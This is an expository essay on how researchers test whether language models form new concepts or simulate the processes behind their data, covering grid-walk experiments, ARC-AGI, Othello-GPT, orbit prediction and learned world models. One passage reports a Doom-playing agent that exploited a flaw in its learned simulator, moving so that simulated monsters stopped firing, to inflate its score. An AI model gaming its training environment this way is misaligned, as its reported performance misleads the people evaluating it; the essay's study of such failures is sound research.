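A correct answer doesn't show whether a model formed a new concept or used one it already had. Several groups have therefore examined models' representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each word of its input.

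Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on a reverse-dictionary task. They showed the model one or more descriptions paired with words, then asked it for the word that matched a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Accuracy rose from 79.5 per cent with one example to 89.5 per cent with 24. The pattern of similarities among the model's representations also became more stable. Its correlation with the pattern after 120 examples rose from 0.80 after one example to 0.97 after 24.

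Xu and colleagues also gave the model a misleading example that paired the description being tested with a wrong label, such as a random string. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. When they added enough correct examples for other things, it returned to the ordinary word. They conclude that the model works out a concept from its relations to other concepts rather than just looking it up. The experiment supports that, but the moon appeared many times in the model's training data, so the result shows how a model finds an existing concept. If the goal had been to teach it a new name for the moon, the return to "moon" would have been a failure.

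Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave familiar words a role they had never had before. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. Then they wandered from square to neighbouring square and wrote down the words in the order they met them. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B saw only this list of words, with no mention of a grid, and had to give a word that could come next. The researchers measured how close neighbouring words were in the model's representations with a quantity called the Dirichlet energy,

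$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where h_i is the average recent representation of word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. As the list grew longer the energy fell, and a two-dimensional plot of the representations came to look like the grid. Soon afterwards, the model's predictions improved rapidly.

Park and colleagues tested words that already have an order by placing the seven days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The two main directions in the model's representations still showed the normal week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model made good predictions based on the scrambled ring. It had added a new structure while keeping the old one, which is a smaller change than the one Carey describes in children who learn to separate weight from density.

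A model could do well on the grid without a map. It could find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it, which is always a valid answer. Park and colleagues compared the model with such a copier. If the words appeared independently, the chance that a given one of n words had occurred after l steps would be

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l$$

For 25 words and 50 steps, the formula gives 87 per cent. The model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then steeply, which does not match the formula's curve. This rules out perfect copying, but the model could still be copying in a way that becomes reliable only after several repetitions. A random walk also takes longer to visit every word than the formula assumes. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which uses the same task, marks the point at which copying becomes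 possible and notes that this point is not an upper limit on learning the grid.

The grid in the plots may also have a simple explanation. Transformers mix information from earlier words into the representation of each word. The preceding word is always a neighbour on the grid, so this mixing alone could draw the representations of neighbours together. But Park and colleagues found that altering the representations along the plotted directions affected the model's predictions, so the model probably makes some use of the pattern.

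*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports a better control against copying. The walk took place on a hidden four-by-four grid, and each square produced one of four words at random. The researchers left out certain pairs of words from neighbouring squares, so the model never saw one follow the other. When they inserted these pairs at the test, the model treated them as possible steps on the grid, which it could not have done by simply copying pairs it had seen.

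Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, then asked whether models can use such a map for anything else. They confirmed that four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo 2 13B, generally formed maps of grids and lines. In one experiment they varied only where the walk appeared. When it was at the start of the model's own reply, the model continued it directly and usually gave a valid word. The models struggled when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting markers came before the answer, even though their maps were equally accurate in both cases. One possible reason is that the markers interrupt copying, since the last thing the model reads is no longer a word from the grid. If so, even the valid answers may have depended little on the map.

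The other experiment required the map. After the walk, the model saw some examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and then had to apply the rule to a new word. The walk doesn't reveal which direction is down, so the model had to infer that from the examples too. The open models did poorly on most versions and did best on the four-by-four grid, where they scored about 40 per cent. For the rule "one square down", guessing any word that had been next to the new word in the walk would score 33 per cent.

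Elimination can achieve nearly the 40 per cent scored on "two squares down", a result that looks better because these pairs never occur in the walk. Only eight words on the grid have another word two squares below them, and the prompt used six of these as examples. Those six pairs account for 12 of the 16 words. Anyone who ruled out those 12 and the query word could guess among the remaining three and be right a third of the time without any map.

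When Lepori and colleagues described the grid in words and coordinates, some of the open models scored over 75 per cent, so these models could learn the rule and mainly had trouble using the map. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, two Google models that reason in writing before they answer, made almost no mistakes when given the description. But when these models and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had to work out the grid from the walk, their scores fell sharply. They did better on lines than on grids. Most people would also need pencil and paper to reconstruct a grid from 1,500 words. All four models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, which may not show the same drop.

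### The ARC puzzles

The best-known test of learning from a few examples is ARC-AGI, which the software engineer François Chollet introduced in 2019. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the left grid into the right one, perhaps by filling every closed shape or moving a block until it hits a wall. The solver must then apply the rule to a new left-hand grid and get every cell of the result correct. The puzzles need no knowledge of language or history. Chollet built them on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas of objects, counting and simple geometry, which people have from early childhood.

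The ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series. In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, a puzzle may combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying actions, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

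| Version | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 64 per cent on average on the public evaluation puzzles | 98 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 60 per cent on average; at least two people solved every puzzle | 77 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People can solve every game | 62.7 per cent (GPT-6 Astra, standard harness, September 2026) |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose extremely fast. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 0.5 per cent as the best result of a leading model at release. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name reached 30.2 per cent in July, and 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. The foundation gives two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the same day in September, the second of which is 99.9 per cent (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

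The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and manages what it can remember. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. This suggests that much of the gap came from failing to keep track of discoveries rather than failing to make them. Keeping and reusing a rule was a separate step in the optimist's loop, and here it may account for as much as 37 points. An assessor who sees only the standard score could conclude that a model can't learn a rule when it had learned the rule and then forgotten it.

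Zahavy granted that these puzzles need an abductive leap, and the scores show that current models can make leaps of this size. It is more doubtful that the scores show concept formation, because every puzzle builds on core knowledge, so its solution combines ideas that the solver should already have. The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, wrote a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. It solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, though it had no way of forming a concept beyond those operations. Brute-force search soon becomes hopeless, since 100 operations in sequences of five already give 10¹⁰ programs. Today's models must therefore be much better at choosing which combinations to try, but that doesn't require forming new concepts.

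Developers can generate as many puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as they want. Raventós and colleagues' result suggests that a model trained on a wide enough variety of these puzzles should learn a general method and solve new ones from the same family. That would be a real ability, but it would not show how the model would do on problems from a different family.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the harder grades because players aren't told the goal and have to define part of the problem themselves. But its designers made sure that ordinary people could solve every game, and people do so with familiar ideas such as keys, doors, obstacles and limited moves. A high score shows that a system can quickly find out which familiar ideas apply to an unfamiliar world. Most people probably couldn't solve a game that required a new basic concept, so it wouldn't fit a test of what people find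 easy.

### Controls for a test of new concepts

Invented symbols are the easiest control. Wang chose "bnik" because the made-up words psychologists normally use, such as "wug", already appear in published studies and might carry associations. Renaming can have a large effect. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues describe a planning test in which a model must stack coloured blocks to reach a goal. GPT-4 solved up to 35.6 per cent of the problems. When the testers replaced the terms with unrelated words or codes but kept the structure, it solved none without an example and 2 per cent with one. These results are old, and a current model might do far better. Success with new names also doesn't prove that the concept is new, since "bnik" may just mean "less than half".

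A second task is more informative, because a concept should help with problems other than the one that introduced it. Suppose a model reads about collisions between ten pucks, in which the changes in speed depend on a hidden number for each puck. When A and B collide, B's speed changes twice as much as A's, and when B and C collide, C's speed changes three times as much as B's. A model that has inferred one hidden number per puck can predict that when A and C collide, C's speed will change six times as much as A's. It can predict the ratios for all 45 pairs after nine well-chosen collisions, while a model that treats every pair as a separate fact must see all 45.

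In the new task, B and C stick together and collide with A. If the hidden numbers are 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, and they add when pucks join, the speed of the joined pair changes 6/4, or 1.5, times as much as that of A. The hidden number is mass, which every language model has read about, so a real test would need numbers that combine in some unphysical way and a few examples to show how. Even then, the idea that objects have hidden properties would be familiar. But this design at least tests whether a model can infer a quantity that nobody put in the prompt, which neither the linear functions nor "bnik" can test.

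A separate control is to delay the question. Lepori and colleagues' formatting markers were enough to disrupt the open models' performance. An experimenter could put a page of unrelated text between the examples and the question, or start a new session in which the model has only its own notes. If the model fails in both cases, the experimenter can state the rule outright and ask again. Success then means that the model was able to apply the rule but either had not kept it or had never worked it out. To tell these apart, the experimenter also needs to ask, right after the examples, a question that the model cannot answer by copying.

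The last check is whether a model applies the rule it states. In *An Incomplete Loop*, Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) gave models five examples of a function such as 20x − 13 and asked for the output at a new input. GPT-4 Turbo was right about 30 per cent of the time from examples alone and 96 per cent of the time when told the function. Across their tasks, models sometimes predicted well without being able to state a correct rule, and how well a model proposed rules was generally only weakly related to how well it learned from examples. In an artificial language of colour words, two models did better with their own proposed rules than with the true ones, even though their own were not always correct.

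These models are now old, but an assessor can run the same check on any model. She asks for the rule, works out what it implies for new cases, and compares this with the model's answers. Randomly chosen cases can easily miss the difference between similar rules. "More than 5" and "more than 5, but not 7" differ only at 7, so with numbers drawn at random from 0 to 100, it would take about 70 questions to have an even chance of asking about 7. Wang discarded such near-duplicates for this reason. It is quicker to list the likely rival rules first and ask about cases where they disagree. If "bnik" might mean "more than 5" or "more than half", one question about 8 apples out of 40 will distinguish them.

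## Testing whether a language model simulates the process behind its data

A model may predict a process correctly without simulating it, just as it may state a rule without applying it. The optimist's loop requires a model that can calculate how a situation would unfold. Researchers have looked for this ability by reading and altering a network's internal activity, checking whether its outputs fit one consistent world, and observing which situations it treats as the same when it learns a new task.

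### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the discs already on the board. For *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from about 20 million games. The network was given neither the board nor the rules, but nearly all the moves it predicted were legal.

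The researchers looked for a board inside the network with a probe, a small separate model that learns to read a fact from a network's internal activity. If h is the list of numbers that the network computes after a move, the simplest kind of probe predicts the state s as

$$\hat{s} = Wh + b$$

where the experimenter fits W and b on positions whose true state she knows. Linear probes of this kind did poorly, but a probe with one more layer misread only 1.7 per cent of the squares. On an untrained copy of the network, it misread about a quarter of them.

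The untrained copy is needed because a flexible probe can learn the task on its own. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from any network that passed the moves along. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed training the probe on random labels as another check. If the probe learns those almost as easily as the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network.

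Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, so Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses it. They altered the network's activity until the probe read a different disc on one square, then let the network continue. Its predicted moves now fitted the altered board, with about 0.1 errors on average, compared with 2.7 without the change. This worked even for positions that no legal game can reach. An intervention like this is much stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that the network uses the information to choose its moves.

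Later work complicated this result. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a linear probe works well after all if it predicts whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. A probe can therefore fail just because the experimenter labeled the state differently from how the network represents it. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which concluded that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules and no single procedure for updating the board.

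The analysis and the intervention are compatible, since a collection of local rules can produce a mostly correct board. However, if a probe misreads 1.7 per cent of squares and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only about a third of the time. Othello-GPT also receives every move as input, so it only has to keep track of someone else's game, which is easier than simulating a situation that nobody has described.

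### A map of Manhattan

An experimenter can also test for a world model without looking inside the network. Vafa, Mullainathan and three colleagues did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. Their transformers learned to give directions between two intersections, and almost every turn they proposed was possible.

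Checking whether the next turn is possible is a weak test, because many different places allow the same turn. The researchers used a stricter criterion from automata theory, under which two routes end in the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. A network with a consistent map should therefore accept the same onward directions from an intersection however the taxi reached it. If two routes end at different intersections, the network should accept some onward directions after only one of them.

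The networks often failed this test. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted a network's directions, it contained streets that do not exist, some of which passed over other streets. Adding detours at a rate of 1 per cent cut the share of successful routes from nearly 100 per cent to about 67 per cent. Networks trained on random journeys formed more accurate maps than those trained on efficient ones, perhaps because random journeys include turns that efficient routes leave out. The test detects inconsistency well, but it covers only directions, so a network could pass it without using its map for any other task.

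### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues designed the inductive bias probe of 2025 to examine what a network carries over to new tasks. The experimenter starts with a proposed world model, which assigns a state φ(x) to each input x. She invents a small task by labelling each state 0 or 1 at random, and fine-tunes the network on some examples, which means training it a little further. She then looks at its predictions m(x) for other inputs. A single set of predictions cannot be right or wrong here, since the labels are arbitrary, so she repeats the procedure many times and calculates two quantities:

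$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = P\big(m(x) \ne m(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB is high if the network gives the same answer for inputs in the same state, and D-IB is high if it tells different states apart. A network that always answered 1 would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero. Because the labels are random, even a perfect learner gives two different states the same label half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative.

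Their simplest world is a row of positions. In MIT's account, Vafa compares it to a frog on lily pads that calls out whether it jumps left, jumps right or stays. They trained five types of network to predict the next call. With five pads, every network's top prediction was always legal, but a program that answered "stay" every time would also score 100 per cent, because staying is always legal. The inductive bias probe was more informative. Its scores were high for two or three pads and fell as the row grew longer. With five pads, the transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, while an older type of network called an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

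In Othello, the networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the board, the networks often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Training had rewarded only predicting the next move, so differences between boards that did not affect that move had less influence on what the networks later learned.

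However, the probe's scores are less useful than the paper suggests for predicting how well a network will do on other tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on three real questions about the Othello board, such as which player has more discs. They report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy on these questions and a combined score, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and conclude that networks with better scores transfer better. But they omit the correlations' signs. When calculated from the published scores of all ten networks, five trained and five untrained, the correlations are the same size but negative, which means that networks with better combined scores tended to do worse on the questions.

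Much of the strength of the negative correlations comes from one untrained network, which had a D-IB of 0.99 because it gave different answers to almost everything, but the correlations stay negative without it. Training on Othello moves also lowered the transformer's D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62 while raising its accuracy on the disc-counting question from 75 to 96 per cent. The trained transformer clearly had useful information about the board, so an assessor should report a network's performance on new tasks alongside its probe scores.

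### The orbit experiment

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment applies the same idea to planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and turned the positions into 20 billion tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in systems it had not seen. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet doesn't move.

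Newton's state vector for a planet consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. The researchers created 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of this vector and fine-tuned the network on each. They compared it with an "oracle", a simple learner given the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

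When they fine-tuned the network to output force, with the poor results already described, they supplied the true values for 1 per cent of the observations from our own solar system. In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, to find out what law the predictions followed. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². On five samples, the program returned five different formulas, including

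$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \quad \text{and} \quad F \propto \sin\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

One of these formulas does not include the distance. When the researchers gave the program the oracle's predictions, it recovered Newton's law all five times, so the search could find the law.

The trajectories could still be accurate because predicting an orbit does not require a force. If the Sun is at the origin, every point on an elliptical orbit satisfies

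$$r = p - \alpha x - \beta y$$

where r is the distance from the Sun and p, α and β are constants. Three positions are enough to calculate the constants, and the network saw far more than three. To time the planet's movement along the ellipse, it needed only the regularity that Kepler described. Nobody has shown that this particular network calculated ellipses, but it could have predicted well that way.

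The five formulas are approximations of one fixed function, not five separate laws in the network. The fine-tuned network was the same each time, and only the sample changed, with each one a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set. If no short formula fits the function, symbolic regression will return whatever happens to fit the sample best, and a new sample will give a new formula. Vafa and colleagues say only that the network extrapolates "as if" it constructs different laws. Their result shows that no simple law of mass and distance describes its predictions.

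The task also involved the planet's mass m, which can hardly be inferred from its orbit. The force on the planet, GMm/r², is proportional to m, but its acceleration towards the Sun, GM/r², does not depend on m. In the simulations, m ranged from a ten-millionth to a thousandth of the Sun's mass, with almost no effect on the orbits. Unlike the network, the oracle received the masses.

The researchers partly allowed for this. In the larger test, they supplied two true force values from each system, and for our own solar system they scaled the forces so that every planet's largest force was 1. They also tried pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the mass ratio can be worked out from how the bodies move around their common centre. Symbolic regression still returned a wrong law, this time proportional to m₁/eʳ. The hidden masses made the main test harder, but they probably don't explain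 the whole failure.

### General language models on the same orbits

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. They repeated the test for five solar systems. Most of the results were poor, though the formulas that symbolic regression found were simpler than those for the small transformer.

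These models had read Newton's law many times, so a lack of the concept cannot explain their failure. In Vafa and colleagues' example prompt, the force times the squared distance is about 0.0212 at each of the known values shown, so a model that guessed the inverse-square law could have calculated every missing value from any one known value. The distance in that example also changes by only about 5 per cent between the first and last observations, so even a smooth curve through the ten known values would have been fairly accurate. Poor answers to such a problem suggest that the models had trouble recognising what the numbers were, or producing 450 of them consistently. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the models can simulate an orbit.

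The researchers gave the general models the trajectories and asked only for the forces. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* wrongly reports that the models predicted the trajectories accurately and then made up strange laws. It correctly notes that the network in the main experiment is about four orders of magnitude smaller than the largest language models.

Press coverage from September 2026 probably describes the 2025 study, so it should not be counted as separate evidence. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that relays a report in *Nature*, describes a model of orbital mechanics from Mullainathan and his colleagues that produced a different wrong law of gravity for each planetary system. This closely matches the 2025 study. The article dates the work to "this July", but MIT's account of August 2025 says the team had presented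 it at a conference in Vancouver the month before, so the newspaper has most likely misdated it by a year.

### Changing the network to recover the force

*From Kepler to Newton*, a new study, examines why the orbit network of Vafa and colleagues failed and how to fix it. It first looks at how the network represented the bins. Each bin starts as an unrelated list of random numbers, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Across a range of 100 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun), this means a typical error of about 11 units, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn.

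The paper calls a map this poor a "deal breaker" for a law that depends on distance. But the network could hardly have predicted positions so well if its map had been off by 11 units, so it must have stored some of the information in a way a linear probe could not read. The paper allows for this possibility.

The researchers then trained their own networks on simplified orbits around a fixed sun. They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, which made the networks' errors build up until planets fell into the sun or flew off. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training largely solved this, presumably because the networks learned to correct small errors. Finally, they varied the context length, the number of recent positions available to the network. The table gives the best linear readout (R²) of each quantity from the network's internal activity:

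| Context length | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

Newton's equation explains why two positions are enough. For a short time step Δt,

$$\mathbf{r}(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\mathbf{r}(t) - \mathbf{r}(t-\Delta t) + \Delta t^2\,\mathbf{a}(t)$$

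where **a** is the acceleration. With only two positions, the network cannot fit an ellipse and has to calculate something close to acceleration. With 100 positions it can fit the ellipse, which also averages out the noise.

This is good evidence that context length affects what a network computes, and it counters the view that an ordinary transformer can never come to represent force. But part of the 0.999 may come from accurate prediction alone. The equation can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions, two of which are the network's inputs and one its output. A linear probe could therefore find something close to the force in any network that predicts the next position accurately and retains its inputs.

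A more convincing test would be to change the force encoded in the network and see whether its prediction changes. In the paper's units, a planet at distance 1 from the sun has an acceleration of 1, and the time step is 0.2. Doubling the encoded force should therefore move the next predicted position about 0.2² × 1, or 0.04, towards the sun. If the prediction doesn't move, the network encodes force but doesn't use it. A test like that of Vafa and colleagues could then show whether the network applies force to other problems.

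People also supplied much of the discovery. The researchers chose a context of two because they knew Newton's equation needs only two positions, and they searched for force because they knew it mattered. Every simulated sun had the same strength, so the network had no masses to infer. By the grades set out earlier, the network encoded a rule in a vocabulary the researchers already had. An earlier success needed even more help. Vafa and colleagues note that Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from orbital data in 2023 with a network whose design already included Newton's laws of motion.

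The result also suggests that better prediction may not lead to better concepts. The network with the longer context predicted more accurately but encoded force less precisely, so a developer who kept the network with the lower error would have discarded the Newtonian one.

### Simulation in reasoning models

A reasoning model can write down each state before calculating the next, so it does not need to keep the whole simulation in its internal activity. Centrum.cz's *AI získala zlato z astronomické olympiády* describes a study of such models that bears on simulation only indirectly. The study, published in *Nature Astronomy* in August 2026, tested five 2025 models on problems from the International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 85.6 per cent on the theoretical problems and GPT-5 averaged 84.2, both good enough for a gold medal. All five models did worse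 on spatial problems, such as picturing how the Sun, the Moon and the Earth line up in an eclipse, and in some categories their scores fell to between 50 and 80 per cent.

The gap suggests that these models were better at calculating from equations than at keeping track of a scene. But the models in the study were also weak at reading graphs and images, and a model that misreads a diagram will fail even if it could simulate the scene. Developers have released stronger models since then.

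In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha tested a problem closer to Kepler's. He simulated 30 years of observations of a sun and a Mars-like planet as seen from an Earth-like planet, removed the labels, and told ChatGPT Pro that the data came from a "nanocircuit" experiment. The model plotted the data, found the main periods and tried combinations of circles. It reached a description equivalent to two planets circling a sun, but never replaced the circles with ellipses. After 67 minutes, it summed up the data as a "rotating ray / breathing-orbit system".

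This was one informal run, and Panchekha concedes that he may have made the task too hard by hiding that the measurements were angles on a sphere. The false label may also have misled the model. The model still got from a table of angles to something like orbits without being told that the data were astronomical, but people had chosen the data and told it to expect a simple geometrical pattern. It also used software to search for curves, so the run does not show whether it could simulate a planet's motion without that help.

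A direct test needs a problem that a shortcut gets wrong. In Vafa and colleagues' row of lily pads, the frog never jumps off the end, so its position is always one plus the number of jumps to the right minus the number to the left. A model can find the position by counting jumps, without tracking the frog from pad to pad. Counting would fail if a jump off the end left the frog where it was. Starting on the leftmost pad, "left, right" would then take it to the second pad, while "right, left" would bring it back to the first. Counting gives the same answer for both, so a model would have to take the order of the jumps into account.

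The assessor can then lengthen the sequences. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99 and never corrects itself, it will get a 100-step sequence entirely right only about 37 per cent of the time. If accuracy falls at roughly that rate as the sequences get longer, this suggests that the model is calculating one step after another. If accuracy stays flat, the model may have found a shortcut, or it may be taking the steps almost perfectly.

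The assessor can also change one position in the model's written reasoning and let it continue, much as Li and colleagues changed the board inside Othello-GPT. If the later positions follow from the altered one, the model is using what it wrote. If they don't, either the model wasn't using the written steps or it noticed the error and corrected it. To tell these apart, she can say that a gust of wind moved the frog, so the model has no error to correct.

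### Forming concepts with a wrong simulation

A simulation can be wrong and still help someone form a concept, as Maxwell's vortices did, but its errors need to be consistent. Asaph Hall's adjusted law of gravity was wrong in the same way everywhere, so astronomers could test it on the Moon and reject it. If a simulation switches between rules of thumb, a conflict between two of its results may come only from the switch.

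A new concept should help with other problems, so Vafa and colleagues' test of new tasks comes closer to testing concept formation than a test of prediction does, though their scores need careful interpretation. A network that predicts orbits with one method and forces with another has no common quantity to name and reuse. An interpreter could find such a quantity by examining a network from outside, but part of the discovery would then be the interpreter's. *From Kepler to Newton* proposes automating this step with a second system that searches a network's internal activity for simple relationships.

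The training data also limit which concepts a simulation can support. No one could measure a planet's mass from Vafa and colleagues' main set of orbits, because the planets in it did not pull on one another. Newton estimated Jupiter's mass from the motion of its moons, which depends strongly on that mass. If the training data contain no case in which two masses lead to different outcomes, a network's failure to distinguish them is no evidence that it cannot form the concept of mass. An assessor should check for such cases before concluding anything from a failure.

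## Testing what a system discovers inside a simulator it can act in

A system that can act inside a simulator can push two planets close together and work out their masses from how they move, even if its training data doesn't reveal them. This works if the simulator includes the planets' pull on each other. But if the simulator is a network trained on recordings in which planets never came close, it extrapolates the outcome from those recordings, and the experiment only shows the system how the network extrapolates.

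### Genie as a laboratory

Zahavy proposes interactive world models as a "synthetic laboratory" for thought experiments. His example is Genie, a family of Google DeepMind models that generate a world in which a user or program can act. A video generator such as Google's Veo takes a written prompt and produces all the frames of a clip, o₁ to o_T, together. An interactive model produces one frame at a time and takes an action a at every step:

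$$p(o_1, \ldots, o_T \mid \text{prompt}) \quad \text{versus} \quad p(o_{t+1} \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t, a_t)$$

The first Genie (2024) learned from video game recordings that did not show which buttons the players had pressed. In training, it had to summarize the change between consecutive frames with one of eight codes, and the codes came to represent moves such as "left" or "jump".

Zahavy thinks Veo makes an apple fall because unsupported things usually fall in its training videos, not because it models gravity. He says a system must be able to intervene and cut the elevator's cable to repeat Einstein's thought experiment. He is right that intervening helps separate causes from correlations. People in videos open umbrellas when it rains, so a model that only continues scenes might learn that umbrellas cause rain. An agent in an interactive model such as Genie can test this by opening an umbrella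 under a clear sky. But Genie was also trained on recordings, so rain might then fall in the simulation. That would be a flaw in the model, but the agent could not distinguish it from a law of nature without checking outside the simulation.

The eight action codes learned from video games are also unlikely to include one for cutting a cable. Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, lets a user change the simulated world by typing an instruction. It keeps a scene consistent for a few minutes, which is long enough for an elevator to fall. But if most of the training footage of falling elevators comes from films, the simulation may show what film directors think would happen rather than what actually would.

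Nwadike and colleagues consider interaction useful but not essential. A language model can look at one clip, change its prompt and use an ordinary video generator to make another. However, the clips may also differ in ways the model did not request, such as the weight of a ball, whereas an experiment has to hold everything fixed except the variable being tested. Starting both clips from the same image would help limit these differences. Zahavy also wants control over the simulation because it partly substitutes for having a body, though Balani and Panda think abduction does not always require one.

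### Learning inside a learned model

An agent can also learn its own simulator. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding World or Predicting Future?*, describe the usual method. The agent acts in the real environment and records what follows, and training then adjusts a model M to reduce its average error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert s' - M_\theta(s,a) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here s′ is the state that actually followed action a in state s. The agent can then practise on the model's predictions instead of in the real environment.

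David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber made this approach well known in 2018. One of their agents had to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom, and its score was the time it survived. A network learned to simulate the game from recordings of random play, and the agent trained only in that simulation. In one setting it scored 2,086 in the simulation but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than the 210 of random play. It had discovered a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulation more random, the agent could no longer rely on exploiting this flaw, and it scored 918 in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game.

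The agent had found a regularity that nobody had told it about, but it held only in the agent's own model. Ha and Schmidhuber could see this because they could compare the model with the real game, a check Einstein did not have for light in 1907.

Later systems are far more capable. DreamerV3 solved more than 150 tasks, according to Ding and colleagues, and learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human data. It alternates between practising in its model and acting in the real environment, so it can keep correcting the model with real results. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned Minecraft from recordings alone and practised entirely in its model. It occasionally collected diamonds in the real game, which can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. This is good evidence that skills learned in simulation can carry over to the real environment. But the recordings came from the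 same game, so the model did not have to be right about an unfamiliar kind of world.

The 2026 survey *World Models*, by Ding and colleagues, describes how DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman play without being given the rules, using a model that predicts only what planning requires. Training gives such a model no reason to keep a detail that never affects the score. Someone looking for a new concept may need that detail, as Newton needed the pendulum clock that ran slow in Cayenne. The survey also cites a proof by Jonathan Richens and others that any agent able to generalise across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model, but the proof does not imply that the model covers anything beyond those goals.

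### Video models outside their training range

Many thought experiments remove friction or weight, or make something move at the speed of light. A simulator for them needs laws that still hold outside its training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video models learn such laws in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, using simple animations of balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or fell. They trained the models on up to 3 million clips, then had each model continue a new clip from its first three frames.

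For a ball rolling at a familiar speed, a model with 310 million weights had a velocity error of 0.012. This is close to the minimum of 0.010, the error from reading velocities off the pixels of a perfect video. For speeds and sizes outside the training range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times larger. More clips and larger models did not reliably reduce this larger error.

The law in question, one of the simplest in physics, is that a ball keeps its speed if nothing acts on it. A model trained on balls with speeds between 2.5 and 4 tended to speed up slower balls. When the training clips also included mirror images, the model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. Another model, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned blue balls into squares, and Kang and colleagues found no exception to this pattern in 1,400 tests. They call this "case-based" generalisation, because the model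 copies the most similar training example instead of applying a rule.

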